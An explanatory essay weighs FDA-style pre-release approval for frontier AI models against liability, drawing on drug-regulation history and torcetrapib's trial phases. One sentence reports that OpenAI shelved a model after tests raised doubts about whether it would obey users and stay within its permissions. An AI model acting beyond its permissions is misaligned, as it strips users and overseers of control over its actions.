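# Drug trials before sale and AI releases without them: should AI models need approval first?

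## Proof before sale and liability after harm: the two approaches

A company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency has reviewed evidence from human trials and approved the sale. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most software and most artificial intelligence (AI) models need no such approval, so their developers decide when to release them. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, argued that AI should need approval too. Hinton told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that a drug maker has to convince the FDA before selling a drug and spends about a billion dollars doing so. AI should face at least as much scrutiny, Hinton added, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report on the episode by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

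Hinton had picked up the idea in Washington. A longer account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), traces it to a closed briefing for US senators. Here and Now's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) places Hinton at a Senate briefing on AI that Bernie Sanders led on September 16. Hinton came away slightly more hopeful about politicians, but noted that senators who attend such a meeting already worry about AI. Hinton does not want development to stop. The proposal concerns who has to show that a frontier model is safe, and when. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so laws that apply to them usually rely on a fixed measure, such as the amount of computation used in training.

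Hinton also guessed, calling it speculation, that matters will get much worse in a year or two. That timeline fits poorly with the comparison to medicines, because human trials of a new drug usually take several years longer than that.

The two approaches differ in who must prove what. Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a product until a government body has reviewed the required test evidence and approved the product. The maker of a new drug must show that the drug works and is safe enough for its purpose. Makers of most software can sell it without prior approval, but they may face liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The person harmed must show, usually in court, that the program caused the damage and that the law holds the maker responsible. Software licences commonly limit how much liability the maker accepts.

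The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because a drug with an unclear record stays off the market while a program with one stays on it. The approaches also differ in who is harmed by delay. While an approval agency deliberates, the maker loses sales and would-be users go without the product. Where an agency can only write safety rules for products already in use, sales continue and people remain exposed to the hazard until the rule arrives.

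Some software does need approval before use. Regulators must approve flight-control software before an airliner carries passengers, and the FDA already approves medical devices that contain AI, as Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues point out in a passage reprinted by the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy. Some countries also require steps before an AI release. China, for example, requires providers of public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register first. Developers can also hold back a product without a regulator. In early October 2026, IT之家 reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and keep within its permissions. But when the decision is the developer's own, no outsider has the power to refuse a release.

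### The tools in between

Governments have several instruments that ask more of a maker than liability does and less than approval.

| Tool | What the maker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | A cyclist whose new brakes fail sues the manufacturer |
| Disclosure | Publish certain facts about the product | Packaged food carries a nutrition label |
| Notification | Tell an authority before selling | A US company must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a supplement with a new dietary ingredient |
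| Self-certification | Declare that the product meets a published standard | US car makers certify their own cars against federal safety standards |
| Third-party certification | Have an independent body confirm that the product meets the standard | A pacemaker sold in the European Union needs a certificate from a private "notified body" |
| Licence | Obtain permission to carry on an activity, which the authority can withdraw | A bank needs a licence to take deposits |
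| Approval | Submit evidence on each product and wait for a yes | A US drug maker needs the FDA's consent to sell a new medicine |

Both notification and approval require a company to send a file to a government office before it sells. If the office does nothing, a company that filed a notification may go ahead once the waiting period ends, but one that applied for approval must keep waiting.

A licence usually covers a firm or a person, while an approval covers a product. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in another passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, list air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking among the industries where firms need permission of this general kind. A drug company needs both a licence to run its factory and a separate approval for each medicine. An AI developer could release ten models in a year on one licence, but would need to apply ten times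 under an approval rule.

Governments usually combine these tools. American car makers, for example, certify their own vehicles but can still face recalls and lawsuits. Stricter tools do not always make products safer. The AI Now Institute finds approval attractive because it makes companies responsible for vetting their systems before release, but also sees two dangers. One is "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork without reducing the risk. The other is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

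### Two errors

A regulator that must approve products before sale can err by approving a harmful one or holding back a good one. The FDA avoided the first error when it kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market. The second error has no equally famous case because its victims are harder to identify. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and may have a lawyer, but a patient who dies while a working treatment is under review looks like any other patient who died of that disease, and the family does not know it has grounds for complaint.

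This lopsidedness affects how officials behave. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the FDA puts far too much weight on errors of commission (approving a drug that turns out to be harmful) compared with errors of omission (keeping a useful one from patients). They attribute this partly to the common mistakes people make about uncertainty and partly to the agency's wish to avoid blame if harm occurs.

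A calculation shows the effect of such a tilt. Let *q* be the chance that a product is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful product goes on sale, and *B* the benefit people lose if a good one does not. Approval is better on average when *q* × *H* is less than (1 − *q*) × *B*, or *q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the regulator should approve any product with less than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If the regulator, worried about bad press, triples the weight on *H*, the threshold drops to 1 in 28, or about 3.6 percent. Products with a risk between 3.6 and 10 percent then stay off the market, although the public would on average gain from having them.

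Whether a heavy weight on *H* is a bias depends on what *H* already includes. If the harm could be permanent, or could spread far beyond the people who bought the product, then *H* should be very large from the start, and a strict threshold follows even if the regulator isn't timid. Much of the disagreement over approval for AI is about how large *H* is.

The case for requiring trials is that better evidence reduces both errors, allowing bad products and withholding good ones. But evidence takes time to collect, and each month of waiting for a product that turns out to be good is a small instance of the second error. When only new products need approval, people who cannot get the new one also keep using the old one, which may be worse and may never have passed a comparable test.

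The first error can also go undetected. If a drug slightly raises the rate of something common, such as heart attacks, no single doctor will notice. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that people often learn about a drug's risks only once it is on the market, despite extensive testing. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after sales begin, a practice called post-market surveillance.

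### When a gate beats a lawsuit

Economists tend to start from liability because, in principle, it can be sufficient on its own. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no official knows what those precautions are.

The principle fails under conditions that the Harvard economist Steven Shavell described in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). He identified four factors that determine the choice between liability and safety regulation: whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run.

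The first problem with liability is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an accident would do $20 billion of damage, and a $60 million precaution would cut its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution saves an expected $200 million, so society should want it. A company with $20 billion in assets would want it too, if it were certain to be sued. But a company with $2 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it only an expected $20 million, and it will rationally do without. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, includes this among the field's standard topics as the "judgment-proof problem".

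The chance of avoiding liability has the same effect on a rich company. If victims trace the harm and win in only one case in four, the $20 billion company expects the $60 million precaution to save it only $50 million, so it too will skip it. Companies often avoid liability in this way when harm appears years later or is spread thinly over a great many people.

Shavell's other two factors often favour liability. A firm usually knows its own product better than an official does, and a regulator has to examine careful firms as well as careless ones, whereas courts hear only cases in which somebody claims an injury. Still, estimates from the 1980s to 2000 put the cost of running the American liability system at a dollar or more for each dollar that reached a victim.

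Shavell concluded that societies have divided the work in a broadly rational way, leaving everyday accidents mainly to the courts and directly constraining activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. This supports safety regulation in general, which includes rules such as speed limits as well as product approval. The case for approving products one at a time needs a further premise, that nobody can write an adequate standard in advance because each new product may be dangerous in its own way. That premise is plausible for new molecules and at least arguable for new AI models.

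Two more considerations favour requiring approval before sale. First, buyers sometimes cannot judge a product's quality even after using it. Someone who takes a pill for a cold and recovers in a week has learned almost nothing about the pill, since most colds end within about a week anyway. Economists call such products credence goods, and reputation and repeat custom do little to drive out bad sellers of them. Second, damages cannot undo some harms, such as death, and improving safety by learning from accidents works badly if even the first accident is intolerable.

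The two approaches can be combined. American drug makers face both the FDA and the courts, and the combination has its own problems. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, show that if the regulator already imposes a binding and well-enforced minimum level of spending on safety, the threat of lawsuits does not increase that spending. It only raises the firm's costs, and with them the price of the drug. Where the minimum is too low or goes unenforced, lawsuits can still lead firms to spend more on safety. Under US Supreme Court rulings, FDA approval shields the makers of medical devices from many injury suits (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008) but generally leaves drug makers open to claims that their warnings were inadequate (*Wyeth v. Levine*, 2009).

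Shavell's questions have mixed answers for frontier models. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, although governments have secret knowledge about weapons that helps in judging which of a model's answers would be dangerous. The richest developers could pay for most accidents but hardly for an epidemic. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which model it was, and the developer will blame the criminal anyway. Requiring approval before release would be fairly cheap to administer because few companies train frontier models, but it would be unworkable for all software. The case for approval depends mainly on the size of the possible harm, and since the worst cases are forecasts, someone who doubts them can accept Shavell's reasoning and still prefer the courts.

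Approval before sale also needs a test that a product can pass or fail. In *He Helped Create Modern AI*, an *Entrepreneur* report on Hinton's proposal, Shibu (2026) asks, "what would it take to get a green light?" A medicine needs evidence that it helps patients with a particular illness more than it harms them. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test, and people will use it in ways that its developer never tried.

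## Sulfanilamide and thalidomide: how drug approval became law

The US Congress began to require drug makers to provide proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Each time, a bill that had been stuck for years passed soon after a drug disaster.

The first federal statute, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, did not require companies to test their drugs. It banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs and made companies list eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on the label. The ban on false labels achieved little, as the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about "Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer", that the ban covered false statements about what a drug contained but not about what it cured. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

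In the mid-1930s the FDA tried to use that rule against Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made with milk sugar and horsetail. Some diabetics were taking it instead of insulin. The seller showed the court thank-you letters from customers, and officials matched some of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale until the law changed.

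### Six gallons of elixir

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. An FDA chronology lists 107 deaths. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

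Selling a poisonous, untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search for bottles. With help from local officials, they recovered all of the 240 gallons except the roughly six that had caused all the deaths.

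The search also showed how easily this kind of harm can never reach the courts. A Georgia druggist reported that only one customer had taken the elixir, without ill effects, but an inspector who asked around town found two more buyers, both of whom had died. A South Carolina doctor denied that any patients had died, when four had. The company's owner expressed regret but added, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

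The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The agency had 60 days to object and could extend that to 180. If it did not object, the company could sell the drug, so the system was closer to notification than to approval. Companies did not have to show that a drug worked, although officials kept some worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes off the market by classifying them as unsafe. The Act also let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, and the FDA barely supervised those tests.

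### Frances Kelsey's questions

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative it had licensed from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal. Europeans had been taking it since about 1957. The FDA gave the file to its newest reviewer, the doctor and pharmacologist Frances Kelsey, because sleeping pills were supposed to be easy to review.

Kelsey described the review in recollections that the FDA later published. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps. Thalidomide looked harmless in animals, but they absorbed it poorly, so the results were weak evidence of its safety. Many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports on patients were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

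A drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not respond to the company's application within 60 days. If a reviewer wrote in time to say what the application lacked, the company had to supply it and the 60 days began again. This happened several times with thalidomide, the FDA historian John Swann explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

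Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose long-term thalidomide patients had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet, a sign of nerve damage. Merrell had not told the FDA about this side effect. In May Kelsey wrote to the company that the burden of proving safety "lies with the applicant" (quoted in Upworthy Science's *How One Doctor Single-Handedly Saved Thousands of Babies from Birth Defects*).

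The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, since a drug that could injure an adult within a few months might injure a foetus exposed for nine. She had also worked on a wartime study which found that rabbit embryos could not break down the malaria drug quinine. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It offered to print a warning on the label but would not run a further study. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that so many people had used the drug that any problem would already have been noticed.

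Doctors in Germany had noticed a rise in malformed babies but had not found the cause. One of them, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the same defects. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale across the United States, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to rule out the drug as the cause.

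On November 30, 1961, Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey said she was very surprised, because the FDA's objections had been largely theoretical and based on the lack of proof that the drug was safe. Since the burden of proof was on the company, Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without knowing what it did to a foetus.

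Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies worldwide, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The United States also had cases, though far fewer. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for trials. The company told them it would soon be on sale and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug. The FDA had the names of only thirty or forty investigators until April 1962, when it demanded the rest and began visiting every doctor to collect leftover pills.

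Although the 1938 Act had kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, the agency linked ten malformed children to these supplies and at least seven more to thalidomide their mothers had obtained abroad. Kelsey thought the true number might be higher, because records were poor and nobody could count the pregnancies that had ended early.

### What changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1958, mainly because of its prices. The companies said the cost of research justified their prices, which drew attention to how poor the research was. The FDA's chief counsel, William Goodrich, later recalled a typical doctor's report in a company's application: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

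Kefauver's bill met years of resistance, which collapsed after the *Washington Post* reported the thalidomide story in the summer of 1962. Both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company can no longer sell a new drug just because the FDA has not objected. The agency has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. It can also withdraw an approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, and suspend it at once if the danger is urgent.

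Companies now also have to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect claimed on its label. The Act defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts who could fairly conclude from them that the drug works. Junod points out that "substantial evidence" is a fairly weak standard in American law, and that a new drug did not have to be better than existing ones. The words "adequate and well-controlled" mattered more because Congress left them undefined, which let the FDA and its advisers decide what a proper trial was. The wording came from a last-minute compromise whose importance the industry did not fully grasp.

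The Act and the regulations that followed in 1963 gave the FDA control over drug trials. A company had to submit animal test results and a trial plan before it gave a new drug to people. Doctors who tested the drug had to supervise its use and could not pass it on to colleagues. The regulations also set out the trial phases that companies still follow. Senator Jacob Javits added a rule that doctors must tell patients when a drug is experimental and get their consent, but doctors could skip this step if they thought it was not feasible or not in the patient's interest.

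The rule on effectiveness addressed a problem that had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide did help people sleep, but it injured foetuses, and Kelsey had stopped it under the safety rule of 1938. The demand for effectiveness came from Kefauver's hearings, where experts testified that most new drugs were no better than the old ones, and the thalidomide disaster then won it the votes to pass. Critics later blamed the rule for a fall in the number of new drugs, so it matters whether there was a real problem for it to solve.

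### The drugs already on sale

Congress also ordered the FDA to check whether the drugs it had cleared for safety since 1938 worked. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment, known as the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty panels of specialists graded each claim on a drug's label, from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". They relied on the FDA's files, evidence from manufacturers, published research and their own experience.

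The panels assessed more than 3,400 drugs, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the review, Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, puts the number of claims at more than 16,000 and gives these results for 1984:

| Result by 1984 | Products |
|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 |
| Not effective | 1,051 |
| Still pending | 167 |
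| Total | 3,443 |

So about a third of the products with a final result had failed. The total is consistent with the FDA's figure, and Junod also reports that the review took more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations off the market.

The share of false claims was probably higher than a third, because a product counted as effective if it worked for at least one use on its label, even if its other claims failed. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) reported the panels' finding that companies could not back up one or more claims for a significant proportion of the products. But a product failed if it lacked good evidence, so some of the drugs that failed may have worked.

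Even so, this is the best evidence that use alone does not separate good drugs from useless ones. Doctors had prescribed some of these products for more than twenty years. If experience had weeded out the useless ones, the panels would have found few. But a doctor who treats eight patients and sees all eight recover cannot tell whether the drug helped, because they might have recovered without it.

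Getting the failed drugs off the market was slow. When the FDA tried to remove Panalba, a combination of antibiotics made by Upjohn, a court blocked it. The agency responded with rules that defined a well-controlled study. A company could get a hearing only if it was likely to produce evidence from such studies, and it needed positive results from at least two. By the end of 1971, the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and found that none justified one. The courts upheld this approach. Yet a few cases were still open more than sixty years after the 1962 law, and a drug may stay on sale until its case is decided.

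### Why companies had so little evidence

Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief". Many had no written plan, and almost none had a plan for analysing the results. Better methods already existed. In 1948 British researchers published a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. It showed that the antibiotic streptomycin worked against tuberculosis.

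In *Dangerous Times* (2018), the Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski blames the companies' incentives. Trials are expensive, and a company with a patent profits from good news about its drug but loses from bad news. A rival has some reason to look for bad news, but it would bear the whole cost while every other competitor shared the benefit. Lawsuits do not solve this, because patients can hardly prove a harm that nobody has studied. A company may even be safer from lawsuits if it never looks for harm. But if it cannot sell the drug without trials, it has to run them and show the regulator the results, good or bad.

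On this view, the FDA's main job is to get companies to produce evidence, and protecting patients from bad drugs is only part of its job. That would explain why American law allows doctors to prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, but doesn't allow the company to advertise it for that use. If the only aim were to protect patients, it would make more sense to restrict the prescriptions too. But the company is the one that can afford a trial, so the law gives it a reason to run one.

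Kapczynski draws on *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Carpenter credits FDA officials with inventing the phases of clinical trials and says the agency sets scientific standards far beyond the United States. Its control over sales helped it decide what counts as evidence that a drug works.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein objects that none of this requires a power to ban drugs. He says the FDA could publish its opinion of each drug and compete with private groups that do the same. Kapczynski replies that private groups cannot demand a company's unpublished data. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with those published in medical journals. Of the 51 trials in the journals, 48 looked positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of the 74 registered trials positive. A private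 group that relied on the journals would have thought the drugs far better than they were.

It is harder to prove that companies produce good evidence only when sales depend on it. Trials improved after 1962, but American funding for medical and scientific research had also grown from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968, and statisticians were gaining influence over how researchers designed trials. No rule about sales prompted the streptomycin trial. The old files are stronger evidence because they show what companies submitted when the law required evidence only of safety.

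The approach also works only if a company can earn back what the trials cost. Kapczynski notes that makers of dietary supplements usually cannot, because natural products are hard to patent. If the FDA required drug-style trials for supplements, many would probably no longer be sold, and no one would have learned whether they worked.

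## Torcetrapib: what each phase of a clinical trial finds out

New medicines still go through the phases of testing that the FDA set out in 1963 before they reach American pharmacies. Pfizer, then the world's largest drug maker, took a heart drug called torcetrapib through almost all of these phases. The company hoped to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, or "good" cholesterol. Torcetrapib did raise HDL, but in the largest trial, patients who took it were more likely to die than those who did not.

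### From rabbits to the first patients

People with high HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL, the "bad" kind that builds up in artery walls, so a drug that blocked CETP ought to raise HDL and lower LDL. Blocking CETP in rabbits slowed the build-up of fatty plaque in their arteries, according to a review by Barter (2009), who was also lead author on the main torcetrapib report.

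Animal tests also help a company spot poisonous effects and choose a safe first dose. Most drugs tested on animals never reach people. Before testing one on people, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application. Besides the animal results and trial plans required since 1963, the application describes how the company makes the drug and gives results from any earlier use in humans, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research. The agency has 30 days to review it and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the investigators are unqualified, but it rarely does. If it doesn't impose one in that time, the trial may begin. So a company only has to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, though it needs the agency's approval to sell one.

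An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also approve the trial. It checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will understand them. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) reports that a board at every centre in torcetrapib's largest trial approved the plan and that the patients consented in writing.

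In phase 1, researchers learn how much of a drug people can tolerate and what it does in the body. This usually takes several months and 20 to 100 people, who are often healthy. Pfizer's researchers gave healthy volunteers a placebo or one of five daily dose levels of torcetrapib for two weeks. HDL rose by 16 percent at the lowest dose and 91 percent at the highest, according to BioSpace's *Torcetrapib Improves Ratio Of HDL To LDL Cholesterol*. An editorial published with the results warned that blocking CETP completely could promote artery disease, but said torcetrapib seemed to avoid this problem by blocking it only partially.

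Phase 2 trials give early evidence of whether a drug works and help set the dose. They involve up to several hundred patients and last from a few months to two years. Davidson, McKenney and colleagues compared four doses of torcetrapib with a placebo for eight weeks in people with low HDL. The drug raised HDL by 9 to 55 percent, depending on the dose. Two of 140 subjects had significant rises in blood pressure.

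The trial had 162 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Torcetrapib in Patients With Below-Average High-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Levels* (2010). Even if all of them had taken torcetrapib and died at the rate Pfizer later saw in much sicker patients, fewer than one in five such trials would have recorded any deaths. Phase 2 could show that the drug changed cholesterol, but not whether that helped anyone.

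### The ILLUMINATE trial

Phase 3 trials test whether a drug does patients more good than harm. They typically have 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years. Pfizer needed far more people because, even among high-risk patients, only a few percent have a heart attack or stroke in a given year.

Between August 2004 and December 2005, Pfizer enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 with cardiovascular disease or diabetes in a trial called ILLUMINATE. They first took atorvastatin, which Pfizer sold as Lipitor, as needed to lower their LDL. They were then randomly assigned, 7,533 to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin and 7,534 to atorvastatin plus a placebo. Pfizer planned to follow them for about four and a half years.

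Only a data safety monitoring board, a panel of independent scientists, could see how the two groups were doing. Nobody at Pfizer had the results. The board compared the groups every month and would act if the difference in deaths was so large that chance alone would produce it less than 1 percent of the time. Researchers usually accept 5 percent, but checking every month creates many opportunities for a false alarm, so the board needed a stricter limit.

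In late October 2006 the board let the trial continue. On November 30 Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease in decades. The next day the board counted 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). If the drug had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur slightly less than once in a hundred trials.

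*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that the board's advice reached Pfizer's chief scientist at seven the next morning. By that evening the company had abandoned torcetrapib, on which it had spent nearly $1 billion.

Patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives these results:

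| Result | Torcetrapib plus atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL after a year (mg/dl) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL after a year (mg/dl) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure after a year (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Patients who died of any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events happen in the two groups, was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death (1.14 to 2.19). Patients on torcetrapib were therefore dying at about 1.6 times the rate of the others. The confidence interval for death is wide, so the true increase could have been anywhere from 14 to 119 percent.

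If a million similar patients had taken torcetrapib for the same length of time, about 4,000 more of them would have died, but the extra deaths would have been spread too thinly for any one doctor to notice.

### Why the result was believable

Four features of the trial made it possible to blame the drug.

One feature of the trial that exposed the drug's harm was the comparison group. Pink Sheet reported that fewer people were dying across the whole trial than Pfizer had expected. If everyone had taken torcetrapib, the company could have compared the deaths with its own forecast and concluded that the drug was safe.

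The comparison was fair because chance decided who took which treatment. If doctors had chosen, they might have given the new drug to their sickest patients, and then more deaths would not have shown that the drug was harmful. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones nobody has thought to measure, especially in larger groups. The original case for HDL did not rest on random assignment. People with high HDL also tend to be slimmer and smoke less, so something other than HDL might have kept their hearts healthy.

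The trial was also double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib. Among other events, the trial counted hospital admissions for unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain, and those admissions depend partly on a doctor's judgement. A doctor who knew a patient was taking a promising new drug might have been slower to send that patient to hospital. Blinding matters less for deaths, which are hard to misjudge.

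Finally, the researchers had chosen the main outcome in advance: the time until a patient died of coronary heart disease, had a heart attack or stroke, or went to hospital with unstable angina. Without that commitment, a company could search the results for any outcome that made its drug look good. A useless drug tested on 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64 percent chance of a "significant" result on at least one of them by luck. Torcetrapib also had real benefits that the company could have advertised, because it improved patients' cholesterol and control of their blood sugar. The temptation has grown since then, because trials now measure more outcomes. Trials registered in 2004 listed a median of three outcomes and those registered in 2025 listed seven, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (2026), although they still typically listed only one as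 the main outcome.

### Better cholesterol, more deaths

HDL was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates save time. Pfizer could see a change in HDL within two weeks in a small group of volunteers, but needed 15,000 patients and more than a year to see the change in deaths.

There was some warning in the blood pressure figures. In October 2006 Pfizer released early phase 3 results that showed an average rise of two points, and it defended the drug. This was less reckless than it now looks, because by the best risk formula of the time, the gain from better cholesterol should have outweighed the harm from higher blood pressure. Williams and colleagues later applied this standard formula, which counts both, to a sample of ILLUMINATE patients. After three months on torcetrapib, their predicted risk of a cardiovascular event had fallen from 6.1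 to 4.6 percent. In the trial itself, the share of patients who had an event was 1.2 percentage points higher with torcetrapib than without it.

A surrogate can mislead because the measurement doesn't cause the outcome, or because the drug does harm that the measurement doesn't capture. Torcetrapib may be a case of both. Two later drugs that block CETP, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, neither reduced heart disease nor caused torcetrapib's harm. A third, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events in a trial of 30,449 people. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events by Lowering Apolipoprotein B Levels*, a review, attributes the benefit to a drop in apolipoprotein B, a protein in LDL and similar particles. On this view, anacetrapib helped by reducing the bad cholesterol, and the extra HDL did little.

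The drug may also have effects that the measurement does not capture. Torcetrapib raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, which can raise blood pressure. But blood pressure alone does not seem to explain the deaths. Among patients on torcetrapib, 1.5 percent of those whose blood pressure rose little or not at all died, compared with 0.9 percent of those whose pressure rose more. Researchers are still looking for the cause. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) lists as possible causes 17 blood proteins that changed in patients on torcetrapib and that genetic evidence links to disease or its risk factors.

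Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007), in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, used ultrasound to examine the arteries of 1,188 patients and found that the drug did not slow the build-up of plaque. Plaque is a surrogate closer to the disease than HDL and was a more accurate signal, but the result suggested only that torcetrapib didn't work. It did not reveal the danger that ILLUMINATE showed.

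Regulators do accept surrogate measures with a better record, such as LDL for statins, and some faster approval routes depend on them. Benchmark scores raise a similar problem for AI models, because developers measure them instead of how the model behaves in use.

### What 3,000 patients can rule out

Suppose a drug causes a rare harm, such as liver failure, in a fraction *p* of patients. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. We can take the highest rate still plausible after a trial with no cases to be the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Then *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

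A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug with no cases therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases is 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−0.3), or 74 percent. At that rate, a company would have to treat 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If ten million people then took the drug, about 1,000 would be harmed.

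The rule of three applies to harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Common harms, such as heart attacks, are harder to detect because researchers have to find a small excess among many ordinary cases. If Pfizer had run ILLUMINATE with 3,000 patients, the same death rates would have produced about 18 deaths in one group and 12 in the other. Even with a harmless drug, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. ILLUMINATE gave a clear result because it was five times the size of the largest typical phase 3 trial.

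A trial that lasts a year cannot reveal a cancer that takes ten years to develop, no matter how many people join. Trials also tend to exclude the frailest patients. ILLUMINATE left out people with unstable illnesses or less than five years to live, some of whom would have taken torcetrapib if it had gone on sale.

### The application to sell

After phase 3, a company that still wants to sell its drug sends the FDA a marketing application with the results of all its trials, the manufacturing details and a proposed label. The FDA's guide still calls for two large controlled trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirming evidence. FDA staff reanalyse the data and may inspect factories and the hospitals that ran the trials.

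The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months, or six if the drug could be a major improvement for a serious condition. That period begins after an initial check of up to 60 days, so the total wait is about twelve months or eight. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*.

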